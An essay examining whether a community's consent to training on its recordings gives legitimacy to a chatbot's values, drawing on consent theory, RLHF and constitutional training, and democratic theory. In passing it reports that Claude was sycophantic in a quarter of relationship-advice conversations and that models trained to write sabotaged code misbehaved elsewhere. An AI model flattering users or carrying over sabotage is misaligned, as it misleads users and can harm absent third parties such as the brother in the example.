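# Consent to Data Use and the Legitimacy of an AI Model's Values

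## How a model gets its values and what consent is supposed to add

Large language models learn to write from very large amounts of text, most of it by people who had no part in building them. Some developers, archivists and campaigners ask communities for consent before training on their text, and some of those who ask believe that consent makes the resulting model legitimate. But besides reproducing a language, a model favours some answers over others, refuses certain requests and treats some arrangements between people as fair. It is a separate question whether a community that agrees to the use of its data has also given anyone the right to decide those matters.

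Suppose the elected council of a small language community agrees, after several public meetings, to let a developer train a chatbot on the community's recordings and texts, which include radio interviews, folk tales, sermons and letters. The chatbot speaks the language well and people like it. A year later, a woman asks it what to do about her brother, who wants to sell land their father left to them both. The chatbot tells her to decide what she herself wants and then see a lawyer. Many older members of the community would have sent her to an aunt who mediates such quarrels. The council's agreement plainly settled that the developer could copy the material and train on it. Did it also settle which of these answers the chatbot should give, or who should choose?

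The case is invented, but both halves have real counterparts. According to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, builds its language models only from material contributed with full consent, and its licence forbids uses such as discrimination. RNZ, the country's public broadcaster, has published the terms of one agreement over recordings involving Te Hiku, which rule out any reuse beyond what the parties agreed and call for a check on how well the tools transcribe dialect and old names. As for the advice, the AI company Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its model Claude, and its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. According to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*, 12% of those requests were about relationships,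 which comes to about 7,000 conversations in the sample. Willison (2026) quotes the study as reporting that Claude was sycophantic (too ready to praise or give way) in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% overall. In a family dispute, that tendency could harm the brother, who is not in the conversation.

### Where values enter a model

Value formation means the steps in training and later steering that determine what a model favours, refuses and treats as fair. These steps are spread over several stages. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) divides the making of a model into data acquisition, pretraining, finetuning, preference tuning and inference (when people use the model). Different people make the decisions along the way.

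First, a developer's staff choose the data sources, discard what they consider worthless or harmful, and decide how often each source will appear. At this stage, the community can refuse the use of its own material or attach conditions to it. But unless it has bargained for more, it has no control over what other material the developer includes, such as advice columns from other countries or a textbook of inheritance law.

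Pretraining comes next. The model starts as a set of random numbers, and the developer runs text through it, adjusting the numbers each time so that the model predicts the next piece of text a little better. The model picks up values because the text is full of people advising, blaming and forgiving one another, and it must learn the patterns in how they do this to predict the text well. The developer chooses the mix of text and the length of training, but no one writes values into the model at this stage or decides, item by item, what it picks up. In a talk at Yale Law School, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, described the hypothesis that a model takes on personas drawn from human writing, so its answers are partly predictions of what a certain sort of person would say (Carlsmith 2026). He cited experiments in which models trained to write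 sabotaged computer code later behaved badly in unrelated ways, as though they had taken on the character of someone who would write such code. He said the evidence is still early.

A pretrained model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, which makes it a poor adviser. Post-training turns it into an assistant. First, people write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate them. Training on preferences, in the form of ratings, usually comes next. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes the two stages by their target, which is a curated answer in the first and a ranking of possible answers in the second.

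The usual method with ratings, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes as turning noisy human preferences into a hidden utility function, works as follows. Raters see two answers, A and B, and pick the better one. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r, on the assumption that the probability of a rater preferring A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

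If 70 raters in 100 prefer the lawyer and 30 prefer the aunt, the best fit puts the lawyer's score about 0.85 above the aunt's. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for straying too far from the model it started with. If the penalty is weak, the chatbot will recommend the lawyer nearly every time rather than 70 times in 100, so users will rarely see the answer that 30 of the raters preferred. (Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, has the same objective but doesn't use a separate reward model.) The raters decide each comparison, but the developer chooses the raters, their guidelines and the strength of the penalty. Experiments in *Value Drifts* (2025) suggest that the examples can affect the model's values more than the ratings do.

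### Training on a written constitution

Ratings leave a model's values unstated, so anyone who wants to know why the chatbot prefers lawyers has to work backwards from thousands of comparisons. Some developers therefore write down how they want a model to behave and train it on the document. Anthropic calls its document a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a comparable document, as the company's formal framework for model behaviour.

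In the original version of the technique, as *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, the developer first has the model revise its answers using excerpts from the constitution, then trains it on the revised answers. A second round of training resembles the one with ratings, except that an AI model applying the constitution, rather than human raters, judges which answer is better. Anthropic has since widened the method. According to its *Claude’s new constitution*, Claude now uses the document to produce several kinds of training material: texts that help it learn what the constitution contains, conversations in which the constitution might matter, answers in keeping with it, and rankings of possible answers. The company then trains later models on this material. Carlsmith says that the constitution matters more for creating and grading training data than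 as a set of rules for the model to look up before each reply. If the training succeeds, the model is honest because it has come to value honesty, without first checking what the constitution would require.

Training does not always succeed, and Anthropic warns readers of the gap between what it intends and how its models behave. Researchers at Anthropic found that demonstrations of good behaviour were often not enough alone. Documents about the constitution, and even fictional stories about admirable AIs, improved behaviour in situations quite unlike the training material.

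It is much easier to establish who decides what goes into a model's constitution than who decides what the model absorbs from a trillion words. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and names the people who wrote it, with Amanda Askell writing most of the text. It also thanks outsiders, including lawyers, AI researchers and a Catholic bishop, who commented on the text but did not decide its contents. Carlsmith says that a very small number of people currently write such documents and that democratic governments ought to be more involved. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, object more strongly that one company drafts the document, puts it into practice, interprets it and can rewrite it. They add that, according to an Anthropic spokesperson, the company would not necessarily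 train the models it supplies to the US military on the same constitution. A developer can therefore keep different sets of written values for different customers.

The last layer comes from instructions given when the model is used. Businesses that build on a model, which Anthropic calls operators, can give it standing instructions, and users can adjust it further. Askell and colleagues describe nested permissions, in which operators customise Claude within bounds that Anthropic sets and users customise it within bounds that operators allow. In one example that applies directly to the woman and her brother, an operator may tell Claude not to discuss emotionally difficult topics even when a user asks, and Claude should simply comply. If the community's radio station ran the chatbot on such a model, it could probably switch off family advice in an afternoon, or have the chatbot mention the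 aunt, but it could not lift the prohibitions that Anthropic treats as absolute.

### Three things consent might do

Consent to data use is permission to collect material and train a model on it. Before the council agreed, the developer would have wronged the community by copying its recordings. After the agreement, it can copy them without wronging the community, as long as it stays within the scope of the consent, which is the set of actions that particular consent permits. A patient who lets a hospital keep her blood sample for research has permitted the research, but she has not appointed the hospital to make decisions for her.

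People can also use consent to authorise someone to decide. The brother and sister might ask their aunt to settle the quarrel and promise to abide by her decision. They then owe that decision some deference even if one of them dislikes it, whereas mere permission creates no such obligation. Political philosophers have long given consent this larger role. *Political Legitimacy* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes John Locke's view that people transfer to a government an authority each of them already holds. Asking people for their opinion differs from both permission and authorisation. Beltoft and colleagues insist that whoever designs a public process for writing a constitution should make clear whether participants are giving advice or hold binding power, since a developer may collect advice without any obligation to act on it.

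Consent may also express endorsement of a result, when people look at what the model does and declare it acceptable. The council signed before the chatbot existed, so it cannot have endorsed the chatbot's advice about land and brothers, though it could do so later, after a trial period. That approval would cover only the version it had tried, because a new round of post-training could change the advice even if the recordings stayed the same.

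A single signature can serve all of these purposes if the people signing understand it that way. Problems arise when they think they are only giving permission and someone else later cites the signature as authorisation.

### Legitimacy, belief in legitimacy, and being right

The word "legitimate" has two established senses. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority. In the normative sense, legitimacy is a standard that a regime can fail to meet even if people believe in its authority. In the case of models, perceived legitimacy is the belief among those affected that a person or body has the right to settle a matter for them, and normative legitimacy is actually having that right.

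People can accept an authority that has no right to decide for them, or ignore one that does. Speakers of a small language who hear a chatbot use their grandparents' idioms may well assume that it also has their grandparents' authority, although nobody has given its maker any. Klaassen and Schroeder suspect that the word "constitution" has a similar effect, lending a company's product the aura of public law without the accountability. Conversely, a council might have every right to decide how the chatbot handles family quarrels, yet half the community might ignore it.

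Neither sense guarantees that the values are correct. John Rawls held that institutions can be unjust and yet legitimate, because legitimacy is a weaker requirement than justice. A court with proper jurisdiction sometimes reaches the wrong verdict, and a stranger at a bus stop who guesses the right one still has no authority to decide the case. Perhaps the lawyer was the better advice. That would show that the developer chose well, but not whether the developer was entitled to make the choice.

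### The argument in four premises

Some people who think a community's agreement makes a model legitimate are considering only the use of the data, and permission may be enough for that. Extending the argument to the model's values requires four premises.

1. The community validly consented to the use of its data.
2. That consent covers the shaping of the model's values.
3. The data in fact determine those values.
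4. The contributors are the people whose agreement is needed.

The first premise establishes that people genuinely consented, freely and with some understanding of what they were agreeing to. The second turns that permission into authorisation. The third connects the authorisation to the chatbot's actual values, because agreeing to be the source of a model's values achieves little if they come from somewhere else. The fourth rules out the possibility that someone with a claim to be asked was left out, such as a neighbouring people who will use the same chatbot, or the brother, if he never belonged to the community that signed.

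If all four held, the model's values would have normative legitimacy. If anyone asked what right the developer had to make a chatbot that favours lawyers over aunts, the developer would have a good answer: the people entitled to decide had agreed to let their own words shape the model. The woman could still object that the advice was bad, campaign for the council to renegotiate, or ignore the chatbot. But she could no longer say that someone with no right to do so had chosen its values for her community.

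The argument would not show that the model's values are correct, or that anyone believes in the arrangement. If one of the premises fails, the community's consent to the use of its data does not give the model's values their authority, but another source still might, such as a vote on the constitution or an elected legislature.

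## Whether permission to use data includes authority over values

The second premise of the argument is that a community's consent to the use of its data also covers the shaping of the model's values. Whether it does depends on what consent permits, a question philosophers have mostly discussed with examples from medicine, sex and borrowed property. Their answers allow a fairly broad reading of the council's agreement, under which the developer may post-train the chatbot in many ways without wronging anyone. But even if the developer is free to choose the values, it cannot claim that the community chose them or agreed to be bound by the choice.

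### What an act of consent permits

Permission like the council's releases someone from a duty, here the duty not to copy the recordings. Dougherty's *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment* treats this as common ground between philosophers who think consent must show in behaviour and those who think it can be purely mental. Manson's *The Scope of Consent* adds that a person who consents keeps her rights and only makes a limited exception to them, for certain people to do certain things. Consent therefore removes a reason the developer had not to copy the recordings. Unlike the siblings' promise to accept their aunt's ruling, it gives no one a reason to follow someone else's decisions.

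People can also make exceptions only to duties owed to them or to those they speak for. Manson's example is parents, who can let a doctor treat their own child but not someone else's. The council can release the developer from what it owes the community, but not from a duty to avoid misleading users in the next valley.

Suppose a woman lends her neighbour her car for errands. She does not know which routes he will take, and he need not ask her, because she has permitted a type of action that includes many possible trips. But if he enters the car in a demolition derby, he wrongs her, even though she let him drive it and did not explicitly rule this out.

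Manson thinks the explanation is largely, but not entirely, that she intended errands and not derbies, because people regularly permit things they have never thought about. Suppose a patient lets a clinician take her blood, and the syringe happens to come from Scotland. She cannot have intended to permit the use of a Scottish syringe, yet the clinician does not wrong her. According to Manson, this is because no one has a duty to avoid Scottish equipment, whereas everyone has a duty not to puncture her skin without permission, and she knowingly made an exception to that duty. On his account, the scope of consent is the set of actions that would otherwise be wrong, that she has the power to permit, and that she intends to permit to particular people. Consent can therefore be broad without being unlimited. Someone who gives a sample to a biobank can permit research that nobody has yet designed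 without permitting the biobank to sell her data or pass it to the police.

Dougherty, in a book also called *The Scope of Consent*, gives private intentions less weight. Woodard, in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, illustrates his view with the owner of a summer home who tells a friend to bring his dog. She is picturing a golden retriever, but he has a Labrador. On Dougherty's view he may bring the Labrador, even if she privately meant to exclude Labradors, because the public meaning of what she said counts for more than an intention she kept to herself. In place of intentions he proposes a Due Diligence Principle, which Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes in full. An action by Y falls within the scope of X's consent if and only if

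- X has given consent and has not revoked it,
- the reliable evidence available to Y sufficiently supports the interpretation that X meant the consent to apply to that action, and
- the evidence Y would have after making the enquiries Y ought to make also supports it sufficiently.

The amount of evidence needed depends partly on the consequences of a misunderstanding. The neighbour clearly fails the test, since he could have phoned the owner to ask about derbies.

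Ichikawa objects to making evidence part of consent itself. Suppose a patient agrees to a biopsy in faltering English, and the doctor then looks into how well the patient knows medical terms. On Dougherty's account, this research can bring the biopsy within the scope of the consent, although the patient has done nothing more. Ichikawa would say that the patient consented all along and that the doctor had a separate duty to check. Woodard makes the more practical objection that people who disagree about the scope of consent will also disagree about which evidence counts. The dispute makes little difference to the developer. If the developer suspects that the council never considered family advice, it ought to ask, whether or not asking helps make the consent valid.

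Some post-training surely falls within the agreement on either account. The council wanted a chatbot that people could talk to, and a model that has only been pretrained is a poor one. The developer probably doesn't wrong the community by training the model to be polite, to refuse dangerous requests, or even to have a mild preference for lawyers. Training it to mock the elders whose voices it learned from would fall outside the agreement, like the demolition derby. The agreement neither requires nor excludes a wide range of values between these extremes.

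### Opposite values under the same permission

The main objection to the second premise starts from an example. Suppose that after pretraining the developer makes two copies of the model, both based on the same recordings and the same agreement. It post-trains the first to defer to family custom and the second to challenge it. When the woman asks about the land, the first sends her to her aunt, and the second tells her that she isn't bound by custom and offers to draft a letter to a lawyer.

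1. The agreement permits the developer to train a chatbot on the recordings and sets no terms for its advice about families.
2. Both the deferential chatbot and the challenging one therefore stay within the agreement.
3. If the community had chosen the values of the deferential chatbot by signing, it would have chosen those of the challenging one by the same act.
4. The two sets of values conflict, and the community did not choose both.
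5. So it chose neither by signing.

The chatbots differed because of a later decision by the developer, such as its instructions to raters or the constitution it wrote. The example is realistic, since researchers have trained models on the same data under different constitutions and compared the results.

Someone might object that the recordings carry values of their own, so the community did choose those values. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) takes a similar view when it describes model training as "consensus on data". On this view, training combines the opinions and values in the text, and the model's answers express the resulting consensus. People who permit the training would then be permitting that consensus, and a developer that post-trained the model to say the opposite would be going beyond the agreement. Experiments are needed to find out how firmly the data determine a model's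 values. But the same paper also says that whoever controls the data has enormous control over which opinions the model represents. If the developer can change the consensus by adding a million pages of advice columns, the contributors did not reach it among themselves. The project behind the paper also ran separate campaigns to collect its community's opinions for alignment, which would have been unnecessary if ordinary training data had already settled which values the model should have.

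A better reply is that the community left the choice to the developer. When the siblings promise to accept their aunt's ruling on the quarrel, she could award the land to either of them, and her ruling still binds them. Voters likewise authorise a legislature that could pass a law or its opposite. The reply is right that consent can be compatible with opposite outcomes and still confer authority, provided that it gives the authority to someone who decides. The objection therefore shows only that the community did not choose the values by signing. To show that the community did not delegate the choice either, one has to look at what the council did.

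The siblings knew there was a quarrel to settle, chose someone to settle it, and promised to accept the result. A council that discusses recordings and signs a data licence has usually done none of these things about family advice. An owner who doesn't specify a route leaves her neighbour free to choose one, but she hasn't promised to go wherever he drives. Similarly, the developer has some freedom where the licence doesn't cover such advice, but the council hasn't promised to accept whatever the developer decides.

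Similar doubts arise about people who shape a model's values much more directly than the speakers on old recordings. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that the people who rate a model's answers might have. They might extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or community opinion, or hold some authority of their own because of whom they represent. Coyne finds it implausible that a lone rater has any authority simply through doing the job. A randomly chosen, representative group might have some, if the developer also agreed to be bound by the group's judgements. In practice, raters often have the first role. The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early model trained on ratings, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with their own judgements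 as a soft cut-off when selecting raters. If comparing a model's answers does not give raters authority over its values, it is hard to see how someone who never saw those answers could acquire it because their letters were used in pretraining.

Coyne also warns that a developer can call its raters independent while making most of the decisions itself, and so appear to hand over responsibility that it still has. A developer would be doing something similar if it answered complaints about its chatbot's family advice by pointing to the council's signature.

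The training method cannot make up for the missing decision either. *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), the research group MINT's summary of a paper by Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov, reports their view that crowdsourcing, training on ratings and constitutional training all fail to give morally controversial answers political legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum reply in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) that this expects the wrong thing of these methods, which put values into a model but do not determine what the values should be. Either philosophers or the public could write the constitution or supply the ratings. This seems right, and it means that even a council that approves a training method by name has not yet said who supplies the values.

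### Consent that covers more than data

The simplest way to repair the premise is to write the values into the agreement. Chadha's *Conditional Consent* distinguishes two ways of placing conditions on consent, and the council could use either. It could consent only to the training of chatbots that refer land disputes to a family mediator, so that training any other sort would still wrong the community. Or it could make its consent as a whole depend on its approving the developer's draft constitution, so that the developer would have no permission until it did.

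Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, doubt that people can specify enough in advance, which they call the scope problem. In their example, a voice actor records material for a speech system and permits its use for audiobooks. The trained model could then imitate him making political endorsements, giving financial advice or delivering hate speech. Because no one can foresee everything such a system might produce, they conclude that informed consent becomes impossible. This conclusion is too strong if it means the actor must foresee each output. As Manson says, people who consent are always ignorant of countless facts about what they are permitting, and a permission limited to audiobooks excludes political endorsements without listing them. But Pistilli and Trevelin are right that a general permission to train leaves a person with very little idea of what will follow.

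Naming a value does not remove the problem entirely. A chatbot that respects family custom might send the woman to her aunt even when the aunt hopes to buy the land cheaply. The agreement should therefore also name someone to decide how the principle applies in such cases. With these additions, the agreement between the council and the developer could confer some authority over the chatbot's values. That authority would come from the clauses about values, though, and the recordings would mainly have given the council something to bargain with. A village that had contributed no recordings could agree to the same principles for its own use of the chatbot, and those principles would have just as much authority there.

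The community could also renew its consent as the model changes. Pistilli and Trevelin's temporality problem is that people consent at one moment, but a model persists, goes through further training and produces text that may train later models. Each of these steps weakens the link between the original permission and what the developer is now doing. They ask whether consent could change with the system. If the council tried each major version on questions like the woman's before the developer could release it, the council would be judging advice it had seen, which is a much better basis for authority over values than a data licence.

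If the council refuses, it might be able to stop the next version but not undo what the last one learned, because it is technically hard to remove data from a trained model. If the developer can respond to a refusal by dropping the language, the council may approve a chatbot it dislikes because people now depend on it. Pistilli and Trevelin also describe consent fatigue, in which people who receive constant requests begin to approve them without much thought. A council that had to approve forty updates a year would probably stop reading them, so it would do better to review fewer changes, chosen for their effect on the chatbot's advice.

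The third of Pistilli and Trevelin's problems, the autonomy trap, is that by consenting people may help create systems that later restrict their own choices. Someone who lets a company collect her financial history may contribute to a lending algorithm that puts her in a high-risk group and keeps her from getting a loan. The problem is subtler for a community that renews its consent. Children who grow up asking the chatbot about quarrels may come to find its answers natural, so that when they sit on the council, their approval is partly a result of the chatbot's influence. This does not make all such consent worthless, since people who take out a mortgage also restrict their later choices, and their consent still counts. The trap matters most where people could not have foreseen the restriction or cannot get out of it. Pistilli and Trevelin argue from examples, so their chapter does not establish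 how common such cases are.

One could argue that contributors deserve a say because the model could not speak their language without them. Unlike an argument from consent, this includes people whom nobody asked. Coyne lists fairness among the grounds that philosophers have offered for authority, alongside consent, good results and democratic representation. It seems unfair for people to carry the burdens of a joint project and have no control over it. If the chatbot learned to preach from a man's sermons, his granddaughter has a good claim to object when it uses his style to sell insurance. It is less clear why the sermons should give her more say than any other user over how the chatbot handles strangers' land disputes.

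Some people with complaints contributed no data. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) asks whether professional artists have a justified complaint against a model that competes with them cheaply, even if it learned only from images in the public domain. If they do, the complaint rests on what the model does to them, not on their data. Contributing data may well be one of several grounds for a say in the model's values. But that say would exist whether or not the council had signed anything, so it cannot show that the signature covered those values.

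### Consent as a source of political authority

Many political philosophers have held that consent can create a right to rule, and their theories can be applied to AI models. A chatbot passes no laws, and *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) considers the objection that few AI systems exercise the kind of power that must meet strict standards of legitimacy. Steingrüber and Baum think that AI systems restrict people more often than they command them. An assistant that refuses to buy meat does not order the user to become a vegetarian, but the company that set the rule has still limited what the user can do with the assistant. Whether this amounts to coercion depends on how easily the user can buy meat some other way. If a chatbot is the only one in its language and people have to use it to deal with the land office, it is more like a government than a chatbot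 with a dozen competitors is.

In *The Grounds of Political Legitimacy*, Peter (2020) divides theories of legitimacy by whether they ground it in people's will, in beliefs or in facts. She objects to each kind and defends a hybrid. John Locke's is the classic example of a will-based theory. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, he writes that no one can be "subjected to the political power of another, without his own consent". In his account, people leave the state of nature by agreeing to form a community, and then owe it to one another to accept the majority's decisions. Natural law limits the authority they hand over, so absolute power is never legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke requires express consent from the founders of a political society but allows later members to join by tacit consent.

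A follower of Locke would therefore look for an act by which members of the community gave someone a limited right to decide how the chatbot should advise them. Permission to copy recordings is not such an act. He might argue instead that people who keep using the chatbot tacitly accept its values.

In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), David Hume argued against the idea that people tacitly consent to a government by staying in its country. A poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives on his daily wages, he wrote, has no free choice to leave. Hume compared him to a man carried onto a ship asleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule by staying aboard when he could leave only by jumping into the sea. Hume added that most people believe they owe allegiance by birth, and that it is absurd to infer a choice from someone who denies having made one.

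Both points apply to the chatbot. If it is the only one that speaks the language, its users' continued use is weak evidence of consent. People whose radio interviews were archived decades before language models existed are in much the same position as the sleeping passenger. Tacit consent would count for more if people could easily switch to a chatbot with different values, which is also the condition under which Steingrüber and Baum see no coercion. But that consent would come from the chatbot's users, many of whom may never have contributed a recording.

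John Simmons, a contemporary defender of Locke's approach, distinguishes whether a state is worth having from whether it has a right to rule particular people. A state is justified if having one is morally better than having none, but it acquires legitimacy over a person only through that person's actual consent. This is a demanding standard that many governments would fail. On this view, the chatbot may greatly benefit a language with few young speakers, but that would not oblige anyone to accept the developer's decisions about family advice. The council's signature would bind only those who had authorised the council to decide such questions for them.

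Joseph Raz's theory does not require consent in the same way. According to his normal justification thesis, a person normally has authority over someone who is likely to act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following that person's directives than by relying on her own judgement. Raz calls this the service conception, because authority is justified by serving those subject to it. A directive from a justified authority replaces some of her own reasons instead of being added to them.

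Under the service conception, whether a model has authority depends on the subject. The woman may do better to follow the chatbot's instructions for filling in a land registry form than to work it out herself. To have authority on whether she should take her brother to court, the chatbot would have to know a good deal about the family and disagree with her when necessary. The sycophancy that Anthropic found in Claude's relationship advice counts against treating such advice as authoritative. The community's recordings might improve the model's advice by teaching it about local custom. They would improve it just as much if the developer had taken them without asking, so the service conception gives consent to data use no special role. A familiar worry is that this approach is paternalistic, because an outsider could claim authority over people simply by judging their interests better than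 they do.

David Estlund describes another way to have authority without actual consent. He argues that when refusing consent to an authority would be wrong, the refusal can be invalid, and the authority may bind the person anyway. He calls this normative consent and uses it to explain how a democratic majority can have authority over those who disagree. In a cholera outbreak, it might be wrong for a household to reject the health office's directions about which wells to close. If the health office sent those directions through the chatbot, they might bind people who had never agreed to anything. It is much harder to argue that a family would do wrong by refusing to let a software company decide how its members should settle quarrels. A company that relied on normative consent would have to explain why people had a duty to accept its authority in particular, and it could not do so by pointing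 to a licence for recordings.

### Whether agreement can make values correct

So far the question has been who may decide, but some people may hope that a community's agreement makes the values themselves right, at least for that community. Whether agreement can do this is a question in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims are and what makes them true.

A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks of them. If it is wrong to cheat a brother out of his inheritance, it remains wrong when a whole village approves. *Justice After Identity* (2026) makes the related point that training a system to maximise the approval of a pool of raters aligns it with that procedure and not necessarily with justice. A realist can still treat agreement as evidence. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority becomes more reliable as the number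 of voters grows, provided they judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. A vote to license the recordings would be evidence about whether licensing them was wise, but the council did not vote on how siblings should divide land. The recordings are not independent judgements on that question either, since many of the speakers may have learned their views from the same few preachers.

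Contractualists give agreement a larger role. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if any principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. Constructivists hold more generally that the correct principles are those a suitable procedure of reasoning would produce, and that there are no independent moral facts for the procedure to discover. In both cases the agreement has to meet conditions. Kant's social contract, for example, is a thought experiment about whether everyone could have consented to a law. Gabriel and Franklin suggest in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?* that a form of contractualism centred on impartial deliberation could identify principles for aligning AI systems.

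In the council's negotiations with the developer, the parties discussed copying, storage and perhaps payment, and each looked after its own interests, as is normal when negotiating a licence. No one asked which principles for family disputes the brother could reasonably reject. Even if every member of the community had signed the licence, that would not have answered the question, because they would have been agreeing to terms for using data. The aunt, the brother and the sister could all give their reasons at a second meeting about family disputes. A contractualist might well take that meeting's conclusions seriously, but the earlier licence would not have helped make them correct.

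For some values, though, a community's views do determine what is correct. Coyne distinguishes standards that hold whatever anyone believes, such as the right dose of a medicine, from those that consist in what a community believes or values, such as whether an expression is offensive. If almost every speaker of the language finds it rude to call an older woman by her first name, then it is rude in that community, and a chatbot that does so has made a mistake. The recordings are excellent evidence of such standards, and a moral realist can accept this. They would be equally good evidence if the developer had stolen them, because consent makes it permissible to use them but does not change what they are evidence for.

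No one is certain which of these views is true, and Steingrüber and Baum think this uncertainty makes democratic approaches attractive. They argue that if developers knew the correct values, they could justify imposing them by showing that the values were correct. Since no one can do this, a fair procedure might provide a political justification instead. By contrast, *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* argues that justifying a decision on its merits cannot show that the right person made it, or made it in the right way. That seems the better view, for the same reason that the stranger at the bus stop has no authority over the court case.

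Experts also have ways of dealing with moral uncertainty that do not require anyone's agreement. Steingrüber and Baum describe a rule called maximising expected choiceworthiness, in which a decision-maker scores each option under each moral theory, multiplies each score by their confidence in that theory, and adds up the results. Suppose a developer is 60% confident in a theory on which individual choice matters most, and 40% confident in one on which family peace matters most. The lawyer scores 5 and the aunt 3 under the first theory, while the lawyer scores 1 and the aunt 9 under the second. The aunt wins by 5.4 to 3.4, even though the developer has more confidence in the theory that favours the lawyer. The rule can justify a choice only if the rule itself is sound, and it does not determine who should set the scores or why their confidence should count. Democratic procedures have a similar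 problem, because people can dispute the rules of a vote, including who may vote.

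## Whose agreement would count: contributors, users or everyone affected

The argument's fourth premise is that the contributors are the people whose agreement the developer needs. But a chatbot has users who contributed nothing, and its advice affects people who never use it. The woman who asks about her father's land uses the chatbot but appears in none of the recordings. Her brother has never given an interview or used the chatbot, but he could lose half a field. The chatbot was trained partly on three interviews their aunt gave the radio station in the 1990s, and it now advises her relatives to see lawyers.

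Suppose the developer promises to follow a vote on what the chatbot should suggest first when someone asks about inherited land: a family mediator, a lawyer, or a talk with the other heirs. About 200 contributors are still alive, most of them old. The chatbot has 3,000 users, many of them from the next valley, where people speak a related dialect and nobody made recordings. Another 2,500 people don't use it but share land with someone who does. The votes might fall like this:

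| Who votes | Mediator | Lawyer | Other heirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living contributors (200) | 120 | 30 | 50 |
| Users (3,000) | 800 | 1,600 | 600 |
| Users and their co-heirs (5,500) | 1,300 | 1,700 | 2,500 |

Each electorate chooses a different rule. The numbers are invented, but real electorates could easily differ this much, and the result would then depend on which electorate votes.

### The all-affected principle

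A common answer in democratic theory is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic democratic intuition that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are subject to forces they can barely control. In AI alignment research, *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) similarly counts people whom a system affects indirectly among its stakeholders, and describes alignment as a negotiation between groups whose values may conflict. Under the all-affected principle, the largest electorate should decide about the land, and contributors should vote only if the chatbot's advice affects them too.

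The political theorist Robert Goodin raised a difficulty for any such rule. People who disagree about who may vote can't settle the matter by voting, because they would first have to agree on who may take part. If the 5,500 vote to exclude cousins who have emigrated, the cousins can reply that they had no vote on their own exclusion. Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, quotes Frederick Whelan's more general version, that democracy is a way for a group to make decisions and therefore presupposes that the group exists.

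The all-affected principle is circular too, because it chooses voters by who is affected, and that depends on what the voters decide and even on which proposals reach the ballot. If someone proposed that the chatbot report land disputes to the tax office, many more people would have something at stake. Goodin concluded that a consistent version would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts this as the only coherent reading, but points out that the principle then can't draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose.

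In *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, Angell and Huseby defend a version of the principle in which the weight of each vote depends only on how much the decision affects the voter. A worldwide electorate would then be less absurd, since most people's votes on the land rule would count for almost nothing, while the brother's and his sister's would count for a great deal. Someone would still have to set the weights, and the siblings would probably disagree about those too.

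Another possibility is to give outsiders less than a vote. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) holds that people have a right to contribute to discussions about technologies that profoundly affect them. The brother could contribute in this way without having a share in the decision. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a related approach based on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people use AI as they wish unless they harm others. That would stop the chatbot from helping the woman forge a will, but it would not settle whether the chatbot should send her to a lawyer. The brother may lose land in a fair hearing without being wronged, and whether that counts as a harm is one of the value questions in dispute.

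The fourth premise still fails. It is hard to say exactly who counts as affected, but the brother clearly does, and a contributors' vote leaves him out.

### Data from one person, effects on another

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen's *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion from the way companies use data. She distinguishes two relations. Consent forms deal with the vertical relation, which is between a person and the company that collects her data. The horizontal relation is between that person and others who share some feature with her, and it exists because the company uses what it learned from her to classify them and predict their behaviour.

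In one of her examples, a former gang member called Adam posts pictures of his tattoos on a website for enthusiasts, labelling them as gang tattoos in the hope of helping to identify other members. A company buys the site and trains a recognition system on the pictures, and the police use the system to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam consented and approves of the result. Giving him stronger rights over his data would not help Ben, because Adam would still consent. It also makes no difference to Ben whether the picture came from Adam or somebody else.

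Old letters could affect the brother in the same way. Suppose many fathers in the valley wrote letters complaining about sons who move to the city and squander their inheritance. A chatbot trained on those letters might advise families to be wary of such sons, and the brother, who moved to the city, would suffer for it even if his own father never wrote one. LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* argues that even if people consented as carefully as possible and were paid a wage for their data, the company could still use the data to act on other people.

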